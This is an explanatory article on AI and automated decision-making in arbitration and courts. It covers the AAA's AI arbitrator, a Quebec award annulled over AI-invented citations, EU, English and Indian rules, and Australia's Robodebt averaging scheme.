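Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects to use the tool in consumer and employment disputes eventually, and much of the groundwork is already in place. *American Arbitration Association Announces New Consumer and Employment Arbitration Rules* (Class Defense Blog, 2025) reports that the AAA now decides consumer claims of $25,000 or less on documents alone unless the arbitrator thinks a hearing is necessary. Previously, either side could insist on a hearing. Consumers have the least say in how their disputes are decided, because their bank or phone company chose the arbitration clause and usually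 the provider too, whereas the parties to a construction case choose to do without a hearing. In a proposed class action in Arizona, consumers accuse the AAA of monopolising consumer arbitration. The AAA has asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*, it argues that the consumers are trying to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into, which is a fair legal point, though the consumers didn't draft those contracts either.

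A similar system has already operated in the Netherlands, where a private company called e-Court offered online arbitration from 2010, mostly for unpaid bills. Health insurers named it in their standard terms, and software did much of the work on each award. Dutch law gave consumers a month to choose an ordinary court instead, but debtors who didn't respond lost that choice. Creditors needed a court's permission to enforce an award, but the court made only a brief check. In January 2018 journalists and an organisation of welfare advisers published investigations questioning whether debtors understood that they had a choice and how much a human arbitrator contributed. Courts put enforcement requests on hold because they wanted guidance from the Dutch Supreme Court, and e-Court stopped taking new cases.

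Under the AAA's current rule, by contrast, silence does not count as consent. If a contractor never answers the joiner's filing, the AI arbitrator can't go ahead. If the AAA moved into consumer cases and kept that rule, few debt cases would reach the AI, because most debtors don't answer. If it instead accepted a clause in the standard terms as consent, it would get those cases but would reproduce much of e-Court.

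### Awards with no human arbitrator

None of the large arbitration institutions appears to offer binding awards without a human arbitrator. In June 2026 Vos said that machine-only arbitration had "not yet become commonplace". JAMS, the AAA's main American competitor, offers AI transcription. The AAA's closest product is the Resolution Simulator, which it launched in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026). It gives one party a non-binding simulated decision, based only on that party's submissions, for use in planning and settlement talks.

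The start-up Arbitrus.ai has gone further than the American Arbitration Association, marketing arbitration by AI alone since 2025. The law is unsettled on whether courts would enforce its awards. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State, pointed out to Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which could include an agreement to let a machine decide. But she considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award.

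An online marketplace that can refund the buyer and charge the seller doesn't need a court to enforce its decisions, whereas the joiner needs one to get his $30,000 from the contractor's bank account. Vos mentions that eBay makes final decisions in about 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours, and he very much doubts that humans decide them.

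## Arbitral awards challenged for undisclosed use of AI

Parties who choose the AAA's AI arbitrator know that software will draft their award. Other arbitrators may use AI without telling anyone, and a party who suspects this has little evidence beyond the text of the award. In April 2026 a court in Quebec annulled an award because none of the authorities behind the arbitrator's reasoning existed. A similar challenge in California had weaker evidence and failed on a technical point. The rules barred both courts from reviewing whether an award was correct, so such challenges expose little besides invented citations.

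### A missed deadline in Quebec

The stakes in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) were not low. Osman, which runs a care centre for adults in Montreal, claimed about 1,225,000 Canadian dollars from the local health authority, now part of Santé Québec. Osman said it had made beds available for almost three years without being paid.

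A national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, the association that represents such centres, gave a centre 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement. The authority last refused payment in November 2021, and ARIHQ sent its notice in August 2024. Santé Québec asked the arbitrator to dismiss the claim as late. He heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim on 8 August, so he never considered whether Osman should be paid.

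Quebec law gives people three years to sue over a contract and forbids them to agree on a different limitation period. ARIHQ and Osman argued that the 90-day rule broke that ban. The arbitrator cited five authorities and held that the rule was a valid "forfeiture" clause, under which a party loses a right by acting too late.

### Five authorities that nobody could find

The losing side looked up the five sources the arbitrator had cited. Nobody could find the first, an article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand. The next three were court decisions whose plausible reference numbers led to unrelated rulings, which Osman filed as exhibits. The last was an arbitral award that supposedly upheld a 30-day deadline in a contract. SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirmed that it did not exist. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day deadline in the Labour Code, so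 it wouldn't have supported the arbitrator's point either.

Santé Québec argued that without an expert witness the court could not conclude that the authorities were false or that AI had produced them. The court disagreed because in a civil case it only had to find this more likely than not, and anyone could look up the reference numbers and see that they led to the wrong cases.

According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, the arbitrator told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, the AI decided nothing and only added citations to a finished decision. The court reasonably inferred from the false citations that he had delegated his authority, but they are also consistent with his account.

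### Why the court annulled the award

The judge rejected the argument about limitation periods because a Quebec court cannot annul an award for a mistake of law, even if the award is "surprising, or even legally tenuous". The judge also thought the result was defensible, because the Court of Appeal had already enforced a contract that required a builder to give notice of a claim within 120 days.

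ARIHQ and Osman succeeded with their other argument, that the arbitrator had not followed the procedure the parties agreed on. As Santé Québec pointed out, AI use is not a statutory ground for annulment, but a breach of procedure is. The judge reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator, here from a list of ten, can expect that person to decide. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because people often realize their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award contains only their own opinion. An arbitrator therefore may not delegate the reasoning to another person or to a program.

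A breach of procedure justifies annulment only if it is serious. The court considers the kind of breach, whether it undermined the integrity of the arbitration and how far it affected the award. A formal error that could not have changed anything is not enough. In this case, the arbitrator relied only on the false authorities, and a party could reasonably think that a proper check would have made him reconsider. On 22 April 2026, the court set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

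The judge noted that only a statute, not a contract, can create forfeiture. The invented cases therefore supported a theory that was probably wrong, although the arbitrator could have reached the same result by treating the 90 days as an ordinary duty to give notice. If he had based the same theory on five real cases that he had misread, the award would have been no better reasoned, but it would almost certainly have stood.

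Other courts might have upheld even this arbitrator's award. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the Quebec provision closely resembles the rules many countries use to review awards. But some courts require the challenger to show that the outcome would have been different without the breach. Osman would have struggled to show that, since a careful arbitrator could also have dismissed its claim. English courts ask whether the tribunal might well have decided differently, which is easier to show. The Quebec judge added that an ordinary appeal might also end differently, because a court that can review the substance may uphold a correct decision despite a flawed procedure.

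### What arbitrators may still do with AI

The court considered some uses of AI acceptable and compared them to the help that judges have long had from clerks, research assistants and translators. It accepted that lawyers use language models to summarise documents, search large files, transcribe recordings and improve wording. In *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux (2026) stress that, according to the court, not every award with false references or AI drafting must be set aside. An award may stand if the AI played a small part or the error concerned a side issue.

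Santé Québec had cited rulings in which Canada's Federal Court upheld immigration decisions made with software called Chinook. The judge found these rulings unhelpful because Chinook is a spreadsheet tool that displays an applicant's data, and the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision. This puts the limit roughly between preparing a decision and proposing one, but an arbitrator can cross it without noticing. An arbitrator who asks a tool for cases that support his view is getting research help, but if he relies on them without opening them, the tool has in effect written that part of his reasons.

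### LaPaglia's case against Valve

The California case involved far less money. John LaPaglia, a customer of Valve's online game shop, Steam, estimated that he had overpaid $3,266.72 because Valve had broken competition law. An AAA arbitrator heard his claim with those of 22 other customers and rejected them all in January 2025. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court to set the award aside. He complained that the arbitrator had combined the claims without his consent, refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and outsourced his role to AI.

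For the last complaint he had only circumstantial evidence.

| What LaPaglia pointed to | Explanation without AI |
|---|---|
| The 29-page award came 15 days after the last brief, over Christmas, just before the arbitrator's trip to the Galapagos | He wrote fast, or had started before the last brief arrived |
| The arbitrator said he had used ChatGPT for an article about his aviation club | An article for a club is not an award |
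| The award contained facts about the game platform Roblox, a deal between Sony and Microsoft, and the Chinese market that were not in evidence | He knew them already or looked them up |
| ChatGPT, asked about a paragraph of the award, thought AI had probably written it | It guessed from the style |

The third item is the strongest, and it would be a problem even without AI, because a party cannot answer facts that the arbitrator brings in from outside the case. The fourth is close to worthless because ChatGPT based its view on awkward, repetitive and overgeneral writing, which people also produce when they are in a hurry.

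Valve dismissed the AI complaint as resting on a law clerk's question to ChatGPT, which left out the rest of the table. It also pointed out that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned the lawyer who represented LaPaglia in the arbitration for submitting citations that AI had made up (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025)).

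In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on 9 December without considering its merits, because a federal court can hear a dispute of this kind only if more than $75,000 is at stake. LaPaglia had won nothing in the arbitration, and even tripled damages would have come to only about $9,800. He said his lawyers' fees would make up the difference but gave no figures to support this. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June. As of June 2026, Law360's case-tracking page, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, showed nothing later than the dismissal.

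Parties to a small claim can still seek review in a state court, but the $75,000 rule closes one route to review in disputes small enough to tempt an arbitrator to save time with AI.

### Errors that leave no trace

The two cases differ mainly in how much evidence of AI use the award itself contained. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out that a cited case was invented, without knowing who invented it or why. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, a commentary on the Quebec ruling, asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI if there were no such obvious mistakes, and LaPaglia's petition suggests that they mostly couldn't.

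Suppose the joiner who fitted staircases in Ohio goes to an ordinary arbitrator, who privately asks an AI tool to summarise the witness statements. One witness wrote that the site was ready in March except for the stairwell. The summary leaves out the exception, and the arbitrator blames the joiner for the delay. The award names the right witness, quotes the right contract and cites real cases. The joiner will see that the finding is wrong, but he can't tell whether the error came from an AI tool or a tired human.

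Even if the joiner could prove that a sentence was misread, it would hardly matter, because American courts must confirm an award despite such mistakes, according to a 2010 appeal ruling quoted in Advocate Magazine's *A trial lawyer's guide to vacatur*. He would have to prove that the arbitrator had handed his role to AI, which a misread sentence does not show.

Human arbitrators have always misread evidence, and courts have always let most of those errors stand. Parties accept this in exchange for a final decision when they agree to arbitrate. But if a hundred arbitrators use the same AI tool and it tends to drop exceptions from witness statements, their awards will share the same kind of error, and a court that sees one award at a time will not notice the pattern.

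### Who found the error and who paid

The Quebec award stood for 257 days. ARIHQ and Osman filed their challenges in early November, only days before the three-month deadline. The court proceedings, including a two-day hearing, took up the rest of the time. When they ended, nobody had decided whether Santé Québec owed Osman anything, more than four and a half years after Osman first asked to be paid.

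The parties who had lost the arbitration had to find all the evidence of AI use themselves. The court awarded them costs, but in Quebec these generally do not cover the winner's legal fees. The court made no order against the arbitrator. Santé Québec, which had not written the award, had to pay the costs and also lost a decision in its favour.

With 1,225,000 dollars in dispute, a challenge was worth the expense. A customer who found five false citations in an award in a 600-euro dispute over a table would probably just pay, because a challenge would cost too much for the amount at stake.

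Under English law, a party can also lose the right to object by not checking the other side's citations early enough. Mayer Brown warns that a court may refuse to hear an objection to invented cases if the party could have found the problem during the arbitration, since a search takes only minutes. This does not apply when the arbitrator adds the false cases to the award without first showing them to the parties.

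### Whether the annulment shows that review works

The court caught the false citations without reopening the merits or using an expert. The ruling should also deter other arbitrators. Mayer Brown calls it the first publicly reported annulment of its kind, and arbitrators who have read about it can expect a losing party to check their citations. An arbitrator who doesn't check citations may well have been careless with the evidence too, so false citations can help identify awards that deserve a second look for other reasons.

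The last argument will probably get weaker. An arbitrator can meet the court's most obvious demand by running the finished award through a citation checker, but passing that check doesn't show that he read the witness statements. As tools get better at citing real cases, invented ones will become rarer, and losing parties will have fewer clues that AI was used. Unchecked summaries may remain just as common, particularly if automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes arbitrators less likely to question a polished draft. Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) reports that experts expect AI to lead to more challenges to awards. These challenges may not uncover more errors, because many may resemble LaPaglia's.

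The Quebec case is decent evidence that courts can police made-up authorities when a party has enough money at stake to look for them, but it doesn't show how often AI leads arbitrators to the wrong result. Nobody knows how many arbitrators use AI because, as a lawyer told Bloomberg Government, the proceedings are confidential.

Disclosure would help a little. The AAA's guidance already tells arbitrators to inform the parties about the AI tools they use and to verify the output. Mayer Brown advises them to keep a record of how they used AI, which would have shown whether the Quebec arbitrator really added the citations last. But the secrecy of deliberations, which the court gave as a reason not to delegate, could also keep the parties from seeing such a record. An arbitration institution could have someone outside the case inspect a sample of these records and compare the AI's summaries with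 the evidence, instead of relying on the losing party to find errors in the footnotes.

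## Laws and court rules that reserve decisions for people

The Quebec court had no rule about AI to apply, so it inferred from the parties' agreement that an arbitrator must do the reasoning himself. Elsewhere, legislatures and courts have begun writing such rules in advance. EU law lets a machine decide alone if a statute authorises this and protects the person affected. The English judiciary doesn't let AI decide the outcome of a case, and a draft from India's Supreme Court wouldn't either. In the United States, a federal court dismissed a lawsuit against a judge in August 2026 without asking whether AI had made her decision, because she would have been immune either way.

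### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A debtor has no contract with the court and has not consented, so a court that automates a decision about him needs a statute that authorises it.

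Organisations used to argue that Article 22 didn't apply to them because a person made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA said that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the woman, and the bank could not explain it.

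Under the ruling, Article 22 is also a ban that applies even if the person never invokes it, which helps debtors who stay silent. A statute that authorises automated decisions must require whoever uses them to keep the risk of errors low and to correct errors. It must also let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

The protection covers only human beings, so a small company that receives a wrong payment order cannot rely on it. Data protection authorities have no power over courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a debtor would have to complain to the courts instead.

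### The AI Act's high-risk category

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, classifies AI as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. The same classification covers AI meant for similar use in arbitration and other out-of-court dispute resolution if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Courts may use high-risk systems that meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act's preamble states that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A preamble guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, so the Act does not explicitly ban machine judgments.

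Purely ancillary tasks fall outside the high-risk category, and a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples. The last column of this table adds the possible consequences of a mistake.

| What the AI does | Draft classification | Possible effect of a mistake |
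|---|---|---|
| Searches for a delivery address | Not high-risk | The order goes to a stranger |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence | Not high-risk | The joiner appears to have finished two months late |
| Sorts claims by type | Exempt | The claim takes a detour |
| Lists facts that a judge's finished draft doesn't address | Exempt | The judge misses a gap, as he might have anyway |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk, even if staff review it | A valid claim fails at the start |
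| Drafts a small claims decision or a payment order | High-risk, with no exemption | The wrong party has to pay |

The classification depends on a system's purpose rather than the harm it can do, which is why the first two rows look too lenient. The Commission assesses connected systems as a whole, so a court can't avoid the rules by splitting a drafting tool into harmless-looking modules. It also says a supplier can't escape the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

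If an arbitration body in the EU used a system like the AAA's AI arbitrator, the system would be high-risk under the AI Act only if its awards were binding. For consumer disputes, the European Commission points to a 2025 amendment of the directive on alternative dispute resolution. Under the amendment, parties must be told when a dispute resolution body uses automated means, including ordinary software, and can ask for a human to review the outcome. The AI Act's rules for courts don't cover tools that the parties use, so a creditor whose AI drafts thousands of faulty claims has no duties under those rules.

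Courts have more time to prepare for the European Union's high-risk rules for the justice system, which were due in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the timetable, and the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that suppliers are supposed to follow. By October they had finished one of the standards, on quality management.

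### Where a rule-based payment order falls

Germany's payment order software probably isn't AI in the legal sense. The AI Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Software that compares a postcode with a town and an interest rate with a ceiling is such a program. If a court replaced it with a language model that performed the same checks and drafted the order, the new system would be high-risk under the Act.

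One reason to treat the two systems differently is that an auditor can read a fixed rule and predict what it will do. But both systems fail in the same way when the debtor's address is out of date. The Commission's example also describes payment orders as cases in which nobody disputes the debt, though the court issues the order before anyone has asked the debtor.

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers simple programs as well as AI. Germany's Code of Civil Procedure expressly permits machine processing of payment orders, and the EU regulation of 2006 permits automated examination for European payment orders, so both have the authorisation the GDPR requires. It is less clear whether they have the required safeguards. A debtor can get a human to intervene by objecting, but few do. If the SCHUFA ruling also requires the court to look for errors itself, a right to object may not be enough,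 although the courts don't seem to have decided this. EU consumer-credit law may separately require a judge to check a loan without being asked, whether or not a machine prepared the order.

Debtors also need to know that a machine was involved. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that Estonia's official description of its payment orders doesn't expressly tell the parties that the initial decision is semi-automatic.

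### England's position statement

In its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, the English Courts and Tribunals Judiciary promises a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the statement a month before he was due to become Master of the Rolls. The statement is much more restrictive than Vos's proposal to let machines decide small claims first.

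According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not decide the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access switched off, and a steering group reviews new uses before they go ahead. Under the central rule, quoted in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026), the responsible judicial office holder must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable.

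Taken literally, the word "every" in the statement sets a demanding standard. The judiciary has tested AI for transcribing hearings, and the only way to verify a whole transcript is to listen to the hearing again. Estonia's courts use a speech recognition tool with a reported accuracy of about 92%, and clerks correct the text where necessary. An English judge with a six-hour transcript will probably check only the passages that matter, which is sensible but doesn't quite meet the standard.

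The statement also doesn't cover default judgments, although they are the largest group. Software that enters a default judgment for a fixed sum doesn't replace a judge's reasoning, because these judgments involve none.

### Whether a machine can be a tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights is harder to change than the judiciary's statement, which the judiciary can revise at any time. It entitles everyone whose civil rights are at stake to a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The European Court of Human Rights doesn't appear to have ruled on whether a machine could be such a tribunal.

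Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights leaves some room for a machine to decide cases. It refers to a tribunal, not a person, and the European Court of Human Rights has long defined a tribunal by its function, which is to decide matters within its competence under legal rules and after a set procedure. Parliament could establish a machine tribunal by law, and the machine would have no personal ties to the parties and no financial stake in the result.

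Independence is harder to establish. The court looks at how a tribunal's members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure and whether they appear independent. A supplier can retrain a model overnight, and the government, which would probably choose the supplier, is a party to many cases. In a 2020 ruling about irregular judicial appointments in Iceland, the court said that a tribunal by its nature consists of judges selected on merit, for both technical competence and moral integrity. That case wasn't about software, so it doesn't settle the question, but it is hard to see how a model could have moral integrity in the sense the court meant. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports a similar objection from the retired Supreme Court justice, who regards judging as a fundamentally human role.

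If letting a machine decide a claim breaches Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, an appeal to a human judge might cure the defect. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), the Strasbourg court accepted that a professional disciplinary body need not satisfy Article 6 if a court with full power over facts and law can review its decisions. A year later, in *De Cubber v. Belgium*, it refused to let Belgium rely on an appeal to excuse a flaw in an ordinary criminal court. A machine that decided small claims inside the county court would be closer to *De Cubber*. It would be easier to defend if it operated outside the court system and parties could get a complete rehearing on request, as they once could at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. England would probably have to widen its narrow grounds for appeal in small claims.

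People can also waive their right to a tribunal, for example by freely agreeing to arbitrate. But a waiver has to be unequivocal, so people don't waive the right by failing to answer a letter they never opened.

### India's draft regulations

India's Supreme Court published draft regulations on AI in courts on 3 June 2026. They would apply to every court in the country and to tribunals and commissions that decide disputes. Under human oversight, AI would be allowed to schedule hearings, check new filings for defects, transcribe, translate and summarise. The regulations would prohibit using it to assess a witness's credibility or predict how a party will behave.

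The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes the draft's main prohibition, which bars any judgment, order or finding of fact or law that comes from an algorithm alone or is made "solely on the basis of AI-generated information, data, or analysis". Because the rule covers orders, it would stop AI from issuing even an uncontested payment order. But as in the EU, ordinary software doesn't count as AI under the draft, so a program like Germany's would probably be allowed.

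DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* (2026), a summary by an Indian data protection body, describes another ban that may go further than intended. The draft would bar courts from using "black box" systems, whose internal reasoning users cannot understand, where personal liberty or legal rights may be affected. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model produces its output, so a strict reading would rule out the summaries and research help that the draft allows elsewhere.

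The oversight rules are more promising. Courts would have to test a system in isolation before using it, audit it at least once a year and report every malfunction, and all High Courts would receive the report. A court that found a faulty interest formula would thus warn the others, which is the right response to an error they may share. However, only the courts' own staff could do the audits, and the source code and data could not leave the courts. This protects sensitive files, but outsiders could not check the results.

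The draft is not yet in force. Comments were due by 20 June, though an association of Supreme Court lawyers submitted recommendations and urged caution in July (LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns*, 2026). Jagran (2026), a Hindi newspaper, still called the rules a draft in late November.

The Supreme Court has meanwhile taken much the same position. In a judgment of 2 July, it criticised two company law tribunals for relying on precedents that AI had invented, and held that courts may use AI only "in aid of adjudication". Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* discusses both texts and where the line falls between assistance and adjudication. It treats a timetable or a chronology of undisputed facts as safe to delegate to AI, and summaries of the parties' arguments as harder to classify.

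### The Nevada immunity ruling

T. Matthew Phillips sued Mari Parlade, a state judge in Nevada, because he believed AI had written her rulings in his family law case. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones. Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human thought is not a judicial act, and that a judge acts without jurisdiction if she delegates all her decisions.

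The federal court dismissed the case on 12 August 2026. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026) explains that the court considered the kind of act Phillips was complaining about, and that how the judge had reached her ruling made no difference. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, this ruling concerned a case before her, and nobody alleged that anything had happened outside her chambers.

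Phillips's case was weak in other ways. Berman points out that no fact in the decision suggests the judge used AI. Phillips represented himself, and the court had separately ordered him to explain why it should not declare him a vexatious litigant, according to Yona's *No Can Sue*. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* stresses that the court did not decide whether a judge may let AI write a ruling.

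The result is consistent with the purpose of judicial immunity, which is to stop losing parties from suing judges. An exception for alleged AI use would invite a lawsuit from anyone who thought a judgment was badly written. A party can still appeal, but an appeal court usually sees only the ruling and the file, and few people would pay for an appeal over 600 dollars. Immunity also means that the threat of damages would not deter a judge from leaving small cases to a machine.

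### A clerk with 200 drafts a day

Suppose a court's AI drafts small claims decisions and a clerk confirms 200 of them a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the clerk has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. Formally, the clerk decides every case and can change any draft, but the clerk rarely changes one.

| Rule | What it looks at | Result for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Whether a person contributes anything real to the decision | Probably an automated decision, which needs a statute |
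| AI Act | What the system is meant to do | High-risk, with or without the clerk |
| English statement | Whether a judicial office holder reviewed, verified and approved the output | Not allowed, unless the clerk holds judicial office |
| Indian draft | Who decided, and whether AI material was the only basis | Not allowed, and a judge who read only the draft would fail too |
| Nevada ruling | Whether issuing the decision is a judicial act | No limit; a judge doing the same work would be immune |

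The first row is the least certain because in the SCHUFA case one company produced the score and another used it, and a court might treat a single institution that does both differently. But European data protection authorities already say that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. They say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber's removal of drivers from its platform and found that the staff's part was little more than symbolic.

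Replacing the clerk with a judge would satisfy the English statement on paper, because the statement doesn't limit how many outputs one person may approve. The AI Act comes a bit closer to addressing the problem. It requires courts to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suppliers to design the system so that those people can stay aware of automation bias. But even a well-trained judge could still have only two and a half minutes for each output.

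India's wording is the most useful of the five because a court can check whether it was followed. If the reviewer saw only the machine's draft, the decision rested solely on AI-generated material, and the case management system can record whether anyone opened the file. That record doesn't show whether anyone read it. At 250 words a minute, a modest small claims file of 3,000 words takes 12 minutes to read, so 200 of them would take 40 hours.

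A clerk could genuinely review 200 applications for payment orders a day. The application is a short form, and two minutes are enough to check the postcode, the interest and the type of claim. The clerk would have considered all the information the court has, which might well satisfy the data protection authorities, but still wouldn't know whether the debtor owes the money.

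## Automated benefit debts in Australia and Michigan

Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan were government systems that automatically decided that people had to pay back benefits. Both spread a person's earnings evenly over a period in which the person had earned them unevenly, so they counted income in weeks when there had been none. A clerk checking forms against this rule could miss the error, because the rule itself was wrong.

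Neither system used modern AI. The faulty step was a division, and Australian government lawyers had warned against it before the launch. A mistake this simple is about the easiest kind for an appeal to expose, yet the Australian government kept using the calculation after hundreds of people won rulings that doubted or rejected it. A subtler error that an AI model repeated across thousands of claims would be harder to catch.

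### How averaging creates a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers covered much longer periods. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that Robodebt divided the tax figure evenly across a period and compared the result with the person's reported earnings for each fortnight.

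Suppose a student works full time in a warehouse for ten fortnights of the year and claims no benefit. For the other 16 she studies, earns nothing and receives a benefit. Her employer keeps her on the books all year. For simplicity, assume that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and that it falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $300 in that fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
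|---|---|---|
| 10 fortnights of work | Earned $1,300 in each | Earned $500 in each |
| 16 fortnights of study | Earned nothing | Earned $500 in each |
| Earnings over the year | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| Correct benefit while studying | $500 a fortnight | $400 a fortnight |
| Debt | None | 16 × $100 = $1,600 |

The department then added a 10% "recovery fee", because it assumed that the overpayment was her fault, which would bring the bill to $1,760.

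Averaging is accurate for someone with the same pay every fortnight. But people mostly claim benefits when they are earning little, so averaging counts some of the income from their higher-earning months as if they had earned it while claiming. Students are especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as an expert who reported to the later inquiry points out on Austaxpolicy.

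The department knew this early on. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the figure staff had worked out by hand, according to a summary of the inquiry's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A person whose figure differed could still owe money. The latest settlement has a category for people whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount the government had collected from them.

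### Who had to prove the income

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each financial year. They looked at the file, talked to the recipient and could require employers to provide pay records. Robodebt instead sent the recipient an income figure and asked for an explanation online. If the person didn't reply, or the department didn't accept the explanation, it used the average. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* shows that recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, though nobody had told them to keep the evidence.

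This was much harder than objecting to a German payment order, which a debtor can do without giving reasons. The student would have to find old payslips, perhaps from a warehouse that had since closed. About 60% of the people in a 2015 pilot didn't respond. Unlike a court, the department was also the creditor, so it gained from every debt that nobody contested.

According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. That is an average of roughly $4,100 each, which many courts would treat as a small claim. The government collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and cutting current benefits. The New Daily (2023) reported that several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

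### The tribunal rulings that changed nothing

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department. In the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Kyrou (2024), the judge who then headed the tribunal, counted 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it.

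The most important ruling came on 8 March 2017. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, had asked the department to explain the legal basis for averaging and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written arguments didn't address the question. Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, and told the department to recalculate the debt in this case from real pay records. The department's lawyers found no error in the ruling and did not appeal.

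The department treated the ruling as binding only in that one case. It could do so largely because the tribunal heard first-level cases in private and did not publish those decisions. An appeal would have gone to a second level, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018 a department lawyer advised against appealing another ruling because this would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

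The department also didn't tell tribunal members about earlier rulings against averaging, although its duty to litigate fairly required it to. Some members kept accepting the method, and the department then cited the disagreement among members as a reason to continue using it.

The manager of the department's appeals branch had not read Carney's ruling. She told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year, which seems feasible. But the branch had already summarized the relevant rulings, and the department's chief lawyer had received a version of the summary that included Carney's by mid-May 2017.

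Other checks failed too. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme, but officials withheld the 2014 legal advice that averaging might not comply with the law. The Ombudsman gave substantial weight to their assurance that the scheme was lawful. That year the department also added a manual step before the averaging, but staff then applied the same formula, so the error remained.

The risk of a public court judgment ended the scheme. In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton sued in the Federal Court, and five days later the department recalculated her debt. A second recipient, Amato, sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised on the legality of averaging, and on 19 November the minister announced that the department would no longer base debts on averages alone.

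### Refunds and settlements

The government refunded about $746 million and cancelled the debts. In a first settlement, approved in 2021, it agreed to pay another $112 million to cover interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with wide powers to obtain evidence, then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants had lacked. The claimants used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was.

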